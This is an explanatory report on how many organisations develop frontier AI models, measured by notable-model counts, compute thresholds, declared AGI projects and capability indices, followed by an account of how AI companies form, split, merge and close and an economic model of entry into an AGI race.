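# The number and diversity of AI research organisations and what they mean for coordination

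## The organisations that build AI and how they are counted

Companies, universities, charities, open collectives and governments all build artificial intelligence (AI) models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means adjusting those numbers on data until the program does its task well, and an AI developer is an organisation that trains models. A firm that only rents someone else's model, or resells it under another name, is not a developer, even if it sells only AI products.

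The number of developers matters because they depend on one another's caution. Suppose every developer could spend three extra months testing a new model for dangerous abilities. All of them might prefer that everyone did so, yet a developer that waits alone loses customers to those that don't. Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which each party gains by not contributing to something that would benefit all. More parties do not always make it worse. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) cites research in which small groups often cooperated better where close contact discouraged free-riding and made monitoring easy, while large groups did better where the task required a lot of total resources. For example, one might want a small group to keep a secret and a large one to raise money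 for a fixed project.

Counts of the developers run from two to 72, depending on what the counter is looking for.

### Kinds of developer and some basic terms

University groups train models as part of their research and pay for them with public grants, often with a company's help. Tsinghua University in Beijing, for instance, built the language model GLM-4.6 with the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI). Large companies fund their research divisions from their own income. Google uses its earnings from advertising and cloud computing to fund Google DeepMind, which grew out of a London start-up that Google bought in 2014. An independent AI company has no parent company to fund it. Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, raises money from investors and sells access to its models.

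Non-profit developers rely on donors and grants. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, which makes the OLMo models, began with money from Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen. Open collectives are looser groups of people from many employers who build a model together and publish it for anyone to use. One such collective, BigCode, produced the code-writing StarCoder 2 models in 2024 with staff and computing power from the companies Hugging Face, ServiceNow and Nvidia. Some governments also fund their own developers. The government of Abu Dhabi funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models.

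Some developers fit two of these descriptions. Fitzgerald and colleagues classified OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as both a private corporation and a non-profit. xAI, Elon Musk's company that makes the Grok models, was independent at first but now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, so it appears in newer rankings as SpaceXAI.

What a model costs to build depends largely on its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training it. The unit is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. For language models a common rule of thumb is

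C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold is a line on this scale above which a law or a researcher treats a model differently.

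A developer releases a model with open weights when it publishes the trained parameters, so that others can run and modify the model on their own machines. Some licences allow any use, some attach conditions, and some permit only research. The main alternative is API access, where customers send requests to the developer's computers and never receive the model itself. According to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API.

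A frontier developer is one whose best models are among the most capable at the time, so the developers that qualify change over time. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led one capability index for about a year after March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months.

### Notable models

The longest-running count comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute with a database of more than 3,700 models going back to the 1950s. Epoch's staff mark a model as notable if it improved on the state of the art, was heavily cited, had more than a million monthly users, has historical importance, or cost over a million dollars to train. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* lists these criteria. Stanford HAI takes its yearly totals from Epoch's database.

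| Year | Notable models | Year | Notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 33 | 2020 | 50 |
| 2015 | 29 | 2021 | 78 |
| 2016 | 49 | 2022 | 91 |
| 2017 | 55 | 2023 | 119 |
| 2018 | 37 | 2024 | 98 |
| 2019 | 68 | 2025 | 95 |

Of the 95 models from 2025, 87 came from industry, one from academia, five from collaborations between the two, and two from other kinds of organisation. American developers helped build 50 of them, Chinese developers 30 and South Korean developers five. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Three of the five criteria (state of the art, users and cost) favour organisations that can pay for the largest training runs, and universities cannot.

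The totals could still change, because Stanford HAI worked from a copy of the database dated 12 February 2026 and Epoch keeps adding older models as their importance becomes clear. The web summary of the same chapter already gives 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025, fourteen more than the chapter itself. That would be enough to turn the small fall from 2024 to 2025 into a rise, unless the 2024 total has grown by a similar amount. The drop from the peak of 119 in 2023 is larger and probably more reliable, although Epoch has also had longer to add models from that year. The 2026 figures were still incomplete on 26 November 2026, so they can't yet show whether the number of models is rising or falling.

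The number of models also differs from the number of developers. Stanford HAI charts the 20 organisations with the most notable models in 2025. OpenAI has 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven and xAI five; DeepSeek, LG AI Research and Tsinghua University have four each; ByteDance, Meta, Moonshot, the University of Illinois and Z.ai have three each; MiniMax and Nvidia have two each; and five organisations have one each. These add up to 90 credits, with a model made by two organisations counted once for each. Four academic institutions hold nine of the credits, although only one model is classed as academic. This is because Epoch treats a model as a collaboration between sectors only if each side supplies at least 30 per cent of the authors, so it classes a model from a company team with a few university co-authors as industry.

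Twenty organisations is one answer to the question of how many there are, but it gives the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, with one model, the same weight as OpenAI with 19. The effective number corrects for this. Take each organisation's share of the total, square the shares, add them up, and divide one by the result:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Economists call the sum of squared shares in the denominator the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure market concentration. If 20 organisations had equal shares, each share would be 0.05, the squares would sum to 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05, and the effective number would be 1 / 0.05 = 20. If one organisation had everything, the effective number would be 1.

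For 2025 it is easiest to square the credits first and divide at the end:

19² + 12² + 11² + 7² + 5² + (3 × 4²) + (5 × 3²) + (2 × 2²) + (5 × 1²) = 806

806 / 90² = 806 / 8,100 ≈ 0.0995

1 / 0.0995 ≈ 10

So the 20 organisations are about as concentrated as ten equal ones would be. OpenAI alone accounts for 361 of the 806. The chart stops at 20 organisations, so it must leave some out. South Korea, for example, has five models, but LG AI Research, the only Korean organisation on the chart, has four. Small organisations hardly affect the effective number, though. Adding ten with one model each would raise the plain count from 20 to 30, but the effective number only from ten to about twelve.

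The same calculation for 2014 to 2025, again for the 20 most prolific organisations, gives an effective number of about eight. Google, including DeepMind, holds 191 of those 661 credits, or 29 per cent. By this measure, the field was somewhat less concentrated in 2025 than over the whole period, mainly because Google's share had fallen to 13 per cent.

### Developers above a compute threshold

Another way to count developers is by who has trained very large models, regardless of the models' importance. Epoch AI has searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute, a threshold that also appears in the European Union's AI Act. It had found more than 30 by June 2025, and its published list still had 33 entries in late November 2026. These came from 12 developers. OpenAI has eight models on the list, Google six and Anthropic five; Inflection, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai have two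 each; Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei and Nvidia have one each. The effective number of developers is about seven.

Epoch's staff found the models by reviewing recent releases from companies with enough hardware for such a training run, and by searching leaderboards for scores as good as those of models known to be above the compute threshold. Estimating the compute is harder because many developers no longer publish the parameter counts and data sizes needed for the formula. Epoch rates nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative.

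Where the inputs are missing, Epoch often estimates a model's compute from its test scores. It fits a curve relating compute to performance on each test, using models whose compute it knows, and reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. To check the method, the researchers hid the true figures for several known models and estimated them from the curves. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model near the 10^25 FLOP threshold on the wrong side of it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. Epoch lists 22 further models as probably below the threshold but cannot rule out that they are above it.

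The count of twelve developers is now too low. The list includes no models from after the first half of 2025. Epoch AI elsewhere estimates 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 and 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. All three estimates are speculative, but the one for Qwen3-Max would make Alibaba the thirteenth developer. The same table has no compute figure for most 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A developer also stays on the list after it stops training large models, so the count can't fall.

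A more serious problem with the threshold is that training compute is no longer a reliable guide to capability. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-4 three years earlier. Yet Kimi K2.5 is far more capable, scoring 148 on Epoch's capability index against GPT-4's 126. That gap is roughly the distance the frontier covered between early 2023 and the summer of 2025. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek, another Chinese developer with strong models, is among the 12.

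The opposite problem is that a fixed threshold becomes easier to cross over time. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and the largest known training run, Grok 4, used about 50 times the threshold. Raising the threshold would help only briefly. xAI's Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch's data to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects more than 200 models above that level by 2030.

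### Declared AGI projects

Both of those counts begin with finished models. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, instead looked for every project that was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He used a looser working definition, AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects, most of them at universities or companies. Three years later, Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the survey and found 72 projects in 37 countries.

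Most of this apparent 60 per cent growth came from a wider search. The second team searched more places, including Crunchbase, a directory of start-ups, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of the 39 projects new to the survey, 26 were found only through the added methods, and many had been running all along. The team corrected the 2017 figure to 70 projects in 36 countries. Between 2017 and 2020, 13 projects stopped and 15 started, so the total rose by two.

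The type of institution changed more. Private companies ran 39 of the 72 projects in 2020, up from 32 of 70 in the corrected figures for 2017, while academic projects fell from 21 to 15. In 2020, publicly traded companies ran six projects, non-profits six and governments three, and seven projects had no institution behind them. Four projects count under two types. The United States led 32 projects, China five and the United Kingdom four.

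Thirty of the 72 projects had about five full-time people or fewer, and some looked like one person's hobby. Only four had around 50 or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, and two Swiss-based efforts to simulate the brain, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Fitzgerald and colleagues call 72 a lower bound because they used only public information and searched mainly in English. They also found six projects that were active in 2017 but had no public presence until later, and suggest they may have missed a similar number in 2020.

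It is hard to say what the 72 projects are a lower bound on, because the survey left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless they said outright that they were trying to build AGI. There were too many deep learning projects to survey one by one, and including them would have swamped everything else. That was a practical choice and defensible in 2020, but deep learning is the technique behind today's frontier models. Of the ten developers within a year of the best model in September 2026, only three had a project among the 72: OpenAI, Google through DeepMind, and Meta through a research project named CommAI. Several of the others did not exist yet in 2020. Because it was based on declared intentions, the survey is still useful for finding small and unusual efforts that don't appear in a table of large models, but within six years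 it had proved a poor list of who might matter.

### Developers near the best model

For questions about racing or agreements, the most relevant count is probably the number of developers that could plausibly take the lead. Anyone counting them must choose how to measure capability and how far behind the leader a developer can be and still be included.

Epoch's measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of nearly 40 tests into one number. Its scale sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering). In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores highest at 162.5, and Google's best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scores 157.1. At 14 points a year, that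 gap of 5.4 points is roughly four to five months of progress.

Counting each developer once, by its best model, gives these numbers for the beginning of September in each year:

| Distance from the best model | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point (under a month) | 1 developer | 2 developers |
| 7 points (half a year) | 5 developers | 6 developers |
| 14 points (a year) | 7 developers | 10 developers |

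The frontier of 2026 had two, six or ten members, depending on the distance used. The boundaries are also imprecise. DeepSeek and Meta miss the half-year line by about a third of a point, but the margin of error on a typical score is two or three points either way, so counting eight developers instead of six would be just as reasonable.

The ten developers look very different in the other counts:

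| Developer | Best score, September 2026 | Notable models, 2025 | Models on Epoch's 10^25 FLOP list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 | 7 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 19 | 8 |
| Moonshot | 157.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Google | 157.1 | 12 | 6 |
| Alibaba | 156.4 | 11 | 0 |
| xAI | 156.2 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 155.2 | 4 | 0 |
| Meta | 155.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Z.ai | 152.0 | 3 | 2 |
| Thinking Machines | 150.2 | not in the top 20 | 0 |

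Four of the ten are Chinese (Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai) and the other six are American. American developers made every model that has held the top score since 2023, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Chinese developers would therefore be left out of a count limited to those that have held the top score in that period, but several would be included if the limit were being within a year of the lead.

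The table also shows that the number of releases is a poor guide to capability. Alibaba had almost four times as many notable models as Moonshot in 2025, but a year later their best models scored within a point of each other. Anthropic led on capability with fewer than half as many notable models as OpenAI. This is partly because developers decide what counts as a separate model. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, which have separate entries in Epoch's index and scores five points apart. Many releases are also deliberately small, because most customers prefer a quick, cheap answer to the best one available.

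Google was in this position in the summer of 2026. It released four of its fast, inexpensive Gemini Flash models in 106 days but did not release the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, which its chief executive had announced for June, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). In early September, Google's best model ranked tenth on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Google ranked seventh among developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It kept releasing models quickly in the autumn, but not every release was a large improvement. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, scored only slightly higher than Gemini 4 Carbon in Artificial Analysis's tests, though it cost about 17 per cent less per task.

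Capability indices also have faults. They cover only the models that someone chose to test, and Epoch's staff prioritise frontier models, so small developers are often missing. They also omit models that developers keep private. Their makers also revise them, which can change the count of leading developers. According to Artificial Analysis, six developers had a model above 50 on its index in July 2026. In September the company added harder tests, and only Anthropic and OpenAI reached 50 on the new version. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been within a point of the leader in July, scored 47 on the new version, although the model had not changed. Measuring each model's distance from the best one is less sensitive to such revisions than using a fixed score, but harder tests can also widen the gaps between models.

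### Which counts are rising and which are falling

The number of notable models in Epoch's count has fallen since 2023, though later additions could change this. Academia's share of that count has fallen to one model out of 95. The number of declared AGI projects in academia fell by more than a quarter between 2017 and 2020, while the total number of declared AGI projects barely changed.

The number of developers above 10^25 FLOP is rising, but a cumulative count against a fixed threshold cannot fall. The number of developers within a year of the best model is more informative, because developers must improve to stay in that count as the frontier advances. It rose from seven to ten over twelve months in which the frontier moved up by more than 12 points.

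Stanford HAI describes frontier systems in 2025 as "increasingly concentrated among a small number of organizations", while Artificial Analysis saw "no consolidation of the race" that year. The capability scores fit Artificial Analysis's view better. Even at the narrowest distance in the table, the number of developers less than a month behind the best model rose from one to two.

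## How AI companies form, split, merge and close

Of the ten developers whose models were within a year of the best in September 2026, four (Moonshot, xAI, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines) were founded in 2023 or later. In the same period, other developers sold themselves, lost most of their staff to a larger company or went bankrupt. Any agreement among developers therefore has to work even as developers appear and disappear. Some of the new developers exist because their founders stopped trusting the developer they used to work for.

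### From university groups to start-ups

AI research began at a few universities. Groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and Carnegie Tech (now Carnegie Mellon) formed between the mid-1950s and the early 1960s. They soon depended on one sponsor, the US defence department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), founded in 1958. When the agency cut its funding for open-ended AI research in the 1970s, much of the field shrank.

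The first large group of AI companies appeared in the 1980s, alongside consortia that governments and computer makers set up in Japan and the United States. The companies sold expert systems and expensive computers designed to run them. Expert systems applied rules that programmers wrote after interviewing specialists. The rules were expensive to keep up to date, and by 1987 ordinary workstations could run the same software for less. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and its larger rival Symbolics did so in 1993.

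In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. They trained it on graphics chips, and large companies saw that they could improve on it by buying more chips and hiring the few people who understood the method. Google bought the trio's tiny company in 2013. Facebook opened a laboratory under Yann LeCun the same year, and Baidu expanded its own in China. Independent companies were rare and hard to finance, and DeepMind, founded in 2010, stayed independent for only four years.

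ChatGPT's success after November 2022 made investors much more willing to fund new developers. In 2023, Moonshot and DeepSeek started in China, xAI in the United States, and Mistral in France, where its founders had worked for Meta and DeepMind. Some of the best-known researchers then began leaving to start their own companies. LeCun clashed with Meta's leadership over the direction of research, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025), and left to build models that reason about the physical world. Rosenberg and Kotite, partners at the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, estimate that companies led by such researchers have raised more than $40 billion since 2024.

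### What a new developer needs

A new AI company needs capital, chips, experienced staff and a working method for training models. Over the past decade, the capital required and the cost of chips and staff have risen enormously, while the method has become almost free.

New AI companies can now raise far more money than OpenAI did in its early years. In 2015 Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, thought that announcing $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he insisted on a commitment of $1 billion, according to emails compiled in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Fortune (2015) reported that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the billion over the next few years. OpenAI never received most of it. By its own account, quoted in Fortune (2024), Musk gave the non-profit less than $45 million and other donors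 gave a little over $90 million. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, raised $1 billion within four months.

The cost of the computing power that a developer needs has risen at least as much. In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing power for $10 million. Ten years later Reflection AI, which is little known outside the industry, pays $150 million a month to rent part of SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre. Chips do far more per dollar than in 2016, but developers' needs have grown faster. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, which Amazon built for Anthropic, cost about $35 billion. Few newcomers can build anything similar. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so new developers often rent from companies they aim to compete with.

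Andrew Tulloch's career shows how much pay for top AI researchers has risen. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year each, then added $100,000 the day after its launch because it feared counter-offers from DeepMind. It also tried to hire Tulloch, but he was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, mostly in shares, and he stayed there after worrying about the pay cut. In 2025, when he was a co-founder of Thinking Machines, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered him up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description of the offer, and he joined the company that October. Only a few dozen people can get offers near this size, but they are the people new AI developers most want to hire.

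The ideas needed to build AI have become easier to find. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas", and that large clusters of computers mattered less than the people who had such ideas. By 2026 a newcomer could look most of them up. Thinking Machines based the design of Inkling, its first large model, on DeepSeek-V3, and refined the model with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as Dong Jing reported in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, citing the Financial Times. DeepSeek and Moonshot had both released their models with open weights.

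Inkling's size suggests how much hardware a developer needs even when it uses other companies' published methods. *Inkling* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) reports that the model has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token, and that it was trained on 45 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters, the usual rule of thumb gives 6 × (4.1 × 10^10) × (4.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's compute threshold. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the company itself did not call the model the best available. Published methods can bring a newcomer to roughly where the leaders were some time ago, but overtaking them still takes unpublished ideas and the chips to test them.

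### From Google to OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI was founded as a rival to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that there was almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had owned DeepMind for a year by then, and according to Tom's Hardware, DeepMind's success was probably one of the major reasons for OpenAI's founding. Musk's emails support this. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

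The founders' remedy was to spread the power around. A foundation would own the technology, and Altman proposed a board of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, to decide how to use it in hard cases. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the launch statement, which described AI as "an extension of individual human wills" that should be as widely distributed as safety allowed. Soon after the launch, in January 2016, a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything could make the world more dangerous, since careless developers could use it too. Sutskever largely agreed, replying that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything helped recruitment in the meantime.

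Within two years the founders had the same fear about one another. OpenAI needed far more money than donors were giving, and Musk wanted to run the company and own a large part of it. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, objected that this could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk also tried to make OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla, but failed. He left the board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023.

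The next split produced Anthropic. Dario Amodei had led work on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and left at the end of that year with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. In an interview summarised by The Decoder, an AI news site, he said he left because he no longer believed that OpenAI's leaders were sincere, and they made the important decisions about governance, safety studies and the release of models. He said technical disagreements were not the reason. In June 2026 he asked why anyone would argue with people when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026).

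These are one side's recollections, and a founder who needs recruits and investors has reasons to describe his departure as a matter of principle. According to The Decoder's summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Amodei also fought with Brockman over control of the language models and felt left out of important meetings, including one with Barack Obama. Safety was probably a real motive, but it is hard to separate from the quarrel over who was in charge.

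### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's support, dismissed Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the following May. Sutskever then founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. SSI planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning a safe AI far more capable than people. Safe Superintelligence describes this as "one goal and one product" and argues that a company without products is free from short-term commercial pressure. Hetzner (2024) noted that the launch statement did not explain how the company would pay its bills or earn investors a return. The company intends to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

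Mira Murati, who had been OpenAI's chief technology officer and briefly its acting chief executive during the 2023 crisis, left in September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines. According to The Decoder, the company avoided the words superintelligence and AGI in its announcement and wrote about people working with AI, adaptable systems and learning about safety step by step from experience. It wants customers to reshape its models for themselves, so it released Inkling with open weights. Its stated mission, to build AI that "extends human will and judgment", is very similar to OpenAI's launch statement of 2015. Murati has not presented the company as a protest against OpenAI's safety record, though she argued in June 2026 that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*).

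Distrust over safety or control helped to create OpenAI, Anthropic, SSI and probably xAI, though Thinking Machines fits the pattern less well. Each split made coordination harder. While Amodei and Altman worked for the same company, a single decision could settle whether to delay a model. After 2021, this required an agreement between two companies whose leaders had parted because they did not trust each other. The people who left also took with them detailed knowledge of how to train large models.

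Researchers may still have a serious reason to leave and start a company. A researcher who loses an internal argument and stays may end up helping to build something dangerous, while one who resigns and starts nothing has little further influence. A founder can try to show that a careful company can also attract customers and talent, which might push others to copy it. The disagreement is about whether a new company does more to make its rivals careful than to speed them up. OpenAI's founders set out to keep Google from developing advanced AI first, and by September 2026 both OpenAI and its offshoot Anthropic were ahead of Google in capability.

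### How the newest companies compare with the leaders

None of the well-funded start-ups founded since 2024 was close to the lead in late 2026. *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares six of them and forecasts when each will first have a model that ranks in the top five on a recognised index. For a company that publishes nothing, credible reporting and expert opinion would have to show that it had reached that level.

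| Company | Founder, and where they came from | Founded | Money raised | Best index score, October 2026 | Median forecast for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | June 2024 | about $8 billion | no model | April 2031 |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin, Google DeepMind | March 2024 | about $4.6 billion | 30 | October 2031 |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, OpenAI | February 2025 | over $2 billion | 26 | January 2032 |
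| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, Google DeepMind | late 2025 | $1.1 billion | no model | October 2036 |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Google | August 2026 | first round still open | no model | January 2038 |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, Meta | late 2025 | about $1 billion | no model | June 2039 |

The scores are from Artificial Analysis's index, on which the top five models then scored between 54 and 58, according to FutureSearch. The start-ups were well behind even among open-weight models, one of which, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 46. Thinking Machines looks better on Epoch's index, where it was just under a year behind the best model in September. The leaders were also still improving. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that on 19 November OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and trailed it by three points on Artificial Analysis's.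 Anthropic was due to list its shares the same day, which would give it a source of capital that the start-ups don't have.

The forecasts deserve less confidence than the scores. The range for SSI runs from November 2027 to July 2039, and the company's research is secret. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), Nvidia decided to invest after a rare look at that research, and will supply chips that raise SSI's computing power about tenfold. But Nvidia gains when its customers buy more chips, so its investment is weaker evidence of the research's promise than it looks. A low ranking may also be a poor guide to the prospects of AMI Labs and Ineffable, which are betting that the leaders' approach will stall.

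Some companies have progressed faster. xAI was about two years old when it carried out the largest training run known to Epoch, and Moonshot was three when it had the third-best developer score in September 2026. These examples suggest that at least one of the six could catch up before the 2030s, although the newcomers of 2026 face much higher training costs than xAI and Moonshot did when they started.

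Investors are still interested. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the company was negotiating a valuation of at least $40 billion, more than three times the $12 billion of its first round in July 2025. Palazzolo had already wondered, in *How Can Investors Continue Funding AI Developers?*, why investors kept funding model makers with no product, and part of the answer is how such companies end.

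### Ways out

The simplest way for an AI company's owners to exit is to sell it. S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2026) described February 2026 as one of the busiest recent periods for AI funding and acquisitions, with capital still concentrating in frontier developers. Sometimes a buyer that cannot acquire a company hires some of its staff instead. Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025 and failed, according to i-SCOOP, and then hired SSI's chief executive, Gross.

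Since 2024 large companies have also made deals to license a start-up's technology and hire its founders and many of its researchers without buying the company. The start-up continues to exist under its old owners. In March 2024 Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million in such a deal and hired most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept that June, and Google made one with Character.AI in August.

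Such deals are quick, and they may escape merger review because the buyer acquires no shares. Britain's competition authority, however, decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, then cleared it. These deals can also make counts of developers misleading, because the start-up remains. Inflection still appears on Epoch's list of developers above 10^25 FLOP, although most of the people who trained its models went to Microsoft.

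These deals limit investors' losses when a start-up fails. Radical Ventures reports that a growing number of investors treat leading researchers as valuable in themselves, since a large company will probably pay for the team even if the business fails. Radical invests in such start-ups and so has an interest in this view, but the Inflection and Character.AI deals did return money to investors. Such returns make it easier for new start-ups to raise money, so these deals, a common way for companies to leave the field, also encourage others to enter it.

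Character.AI's later history shows the limits of this protection, since those who took their money out in 2024 did far better than those who were still owed money in 2026. The company, which lets users talk to invented characters, had been worth more than $1 billion. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for its licence and rehired its two founders. The remaining company faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, and announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In December it said that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval.

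xAI left the ranks of independent companies without leaving the field. When SpaceX, which Musk also controls, absorbed it in February 2026, there was one fewer company but the same number of frontier developers. SpaceX also became a landlord to other developers, including Reflection, whose lease on Colossus 2 either side can end at 90 days' notice.

### A model of who enters the race

Rising costs and high-priced failures would seem to favour a small field. The economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri (2019) predicted exactly that with an all-pay contest, a game in which every entrant pays and only one wins. In their model the prize is AGI, which is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to anyone else. If team 1 puts in effort x₁ and team 2 puts in x₂, team 1's chance of winning is

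p₁ = a₁ × x₁ / (b₁ + x₁ + x₂)

Here a₁ is the best chance that the team's technology could ever give it, and b₁ is the difficulty of the research. If b₁ is above zero, the team falls short of a₁ even when nobody competes. Each unit of effort costs c₁. The team wants the highest possible chance of winning, provided it doesn't expect to lose money:

p₁ − c₁ × x₁ ≥ 0

More effort always raises p₁, so the team keeps spending until it expects only to break even. Setting the two sides equal and rearranging gives

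x₁ + x₂ = a₁ / c₁ − b₁

Naudé and Dimitri call the right-hand side the team's competition coefficient, ρ₁, which is the total effort by both teams at which team 1 just breaks even. If ρ₁ is larger than ρ₂, team 1 can push the total past team 2's break-even point without passing its own. The only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own) is then for team 1 to put in effort ρ₁ and team 2 to stay out. With more than two teams, only those with the highest coefficient can take part.

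Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion and we measure effort as a fraction of that, so c = 1. Team A's technology gives it at most a 0.6 chance of winning, team B's gives it at most 0.5, and b is 0.2 for both. Team A's coefficient is then 0.4 and team B's is 0.3. Team A spends $40 billion and wins with probability 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.4, so its chance of winning is worth $40 billion, the same as it spent. Team B stays out because its first dollar would return only 0.5 / 0.6 of a dollar, or about 83 cents.

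The result depends on what the teams want. If team A cared about profit instead of victory, it would spend only about $15 billion when alone. That is below team B's break-even point of $30 billion, so B would enter. In the new equilibrium, A spends about $8 billion and B about $22 billion. B, though technically weaker, then has a 22 per cent chance of winning, against A's 10 per cent.

Naudé and Dimitri add a second prize for an AI that is valuable but not dominant. This prize raises spending, but the team with the highest coefficient still keeps the others out. They suggest that governments could offer such a prize through public purchasing and tax the winner more heavily the more dangerous its AI is. A tax at rate t lowers the coefficient to (1 − t) × a / c − b, so in the example a rate of two thirds would stop even team A. They concede that the tax would eventually need international agreement,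 because companies can move to avoid it.

### How the prediction has held up

Naudé and Dimitri expected perhaps half a dozen serious competitors. By one measure they were right, since six developers were within half a year of the best model in September 2026. As evidence of concentration, they cited American patent applications in machine learning, which Amazon, IBM and Google dominated, but of those three only Google was among the ten developers within a year of the lead.

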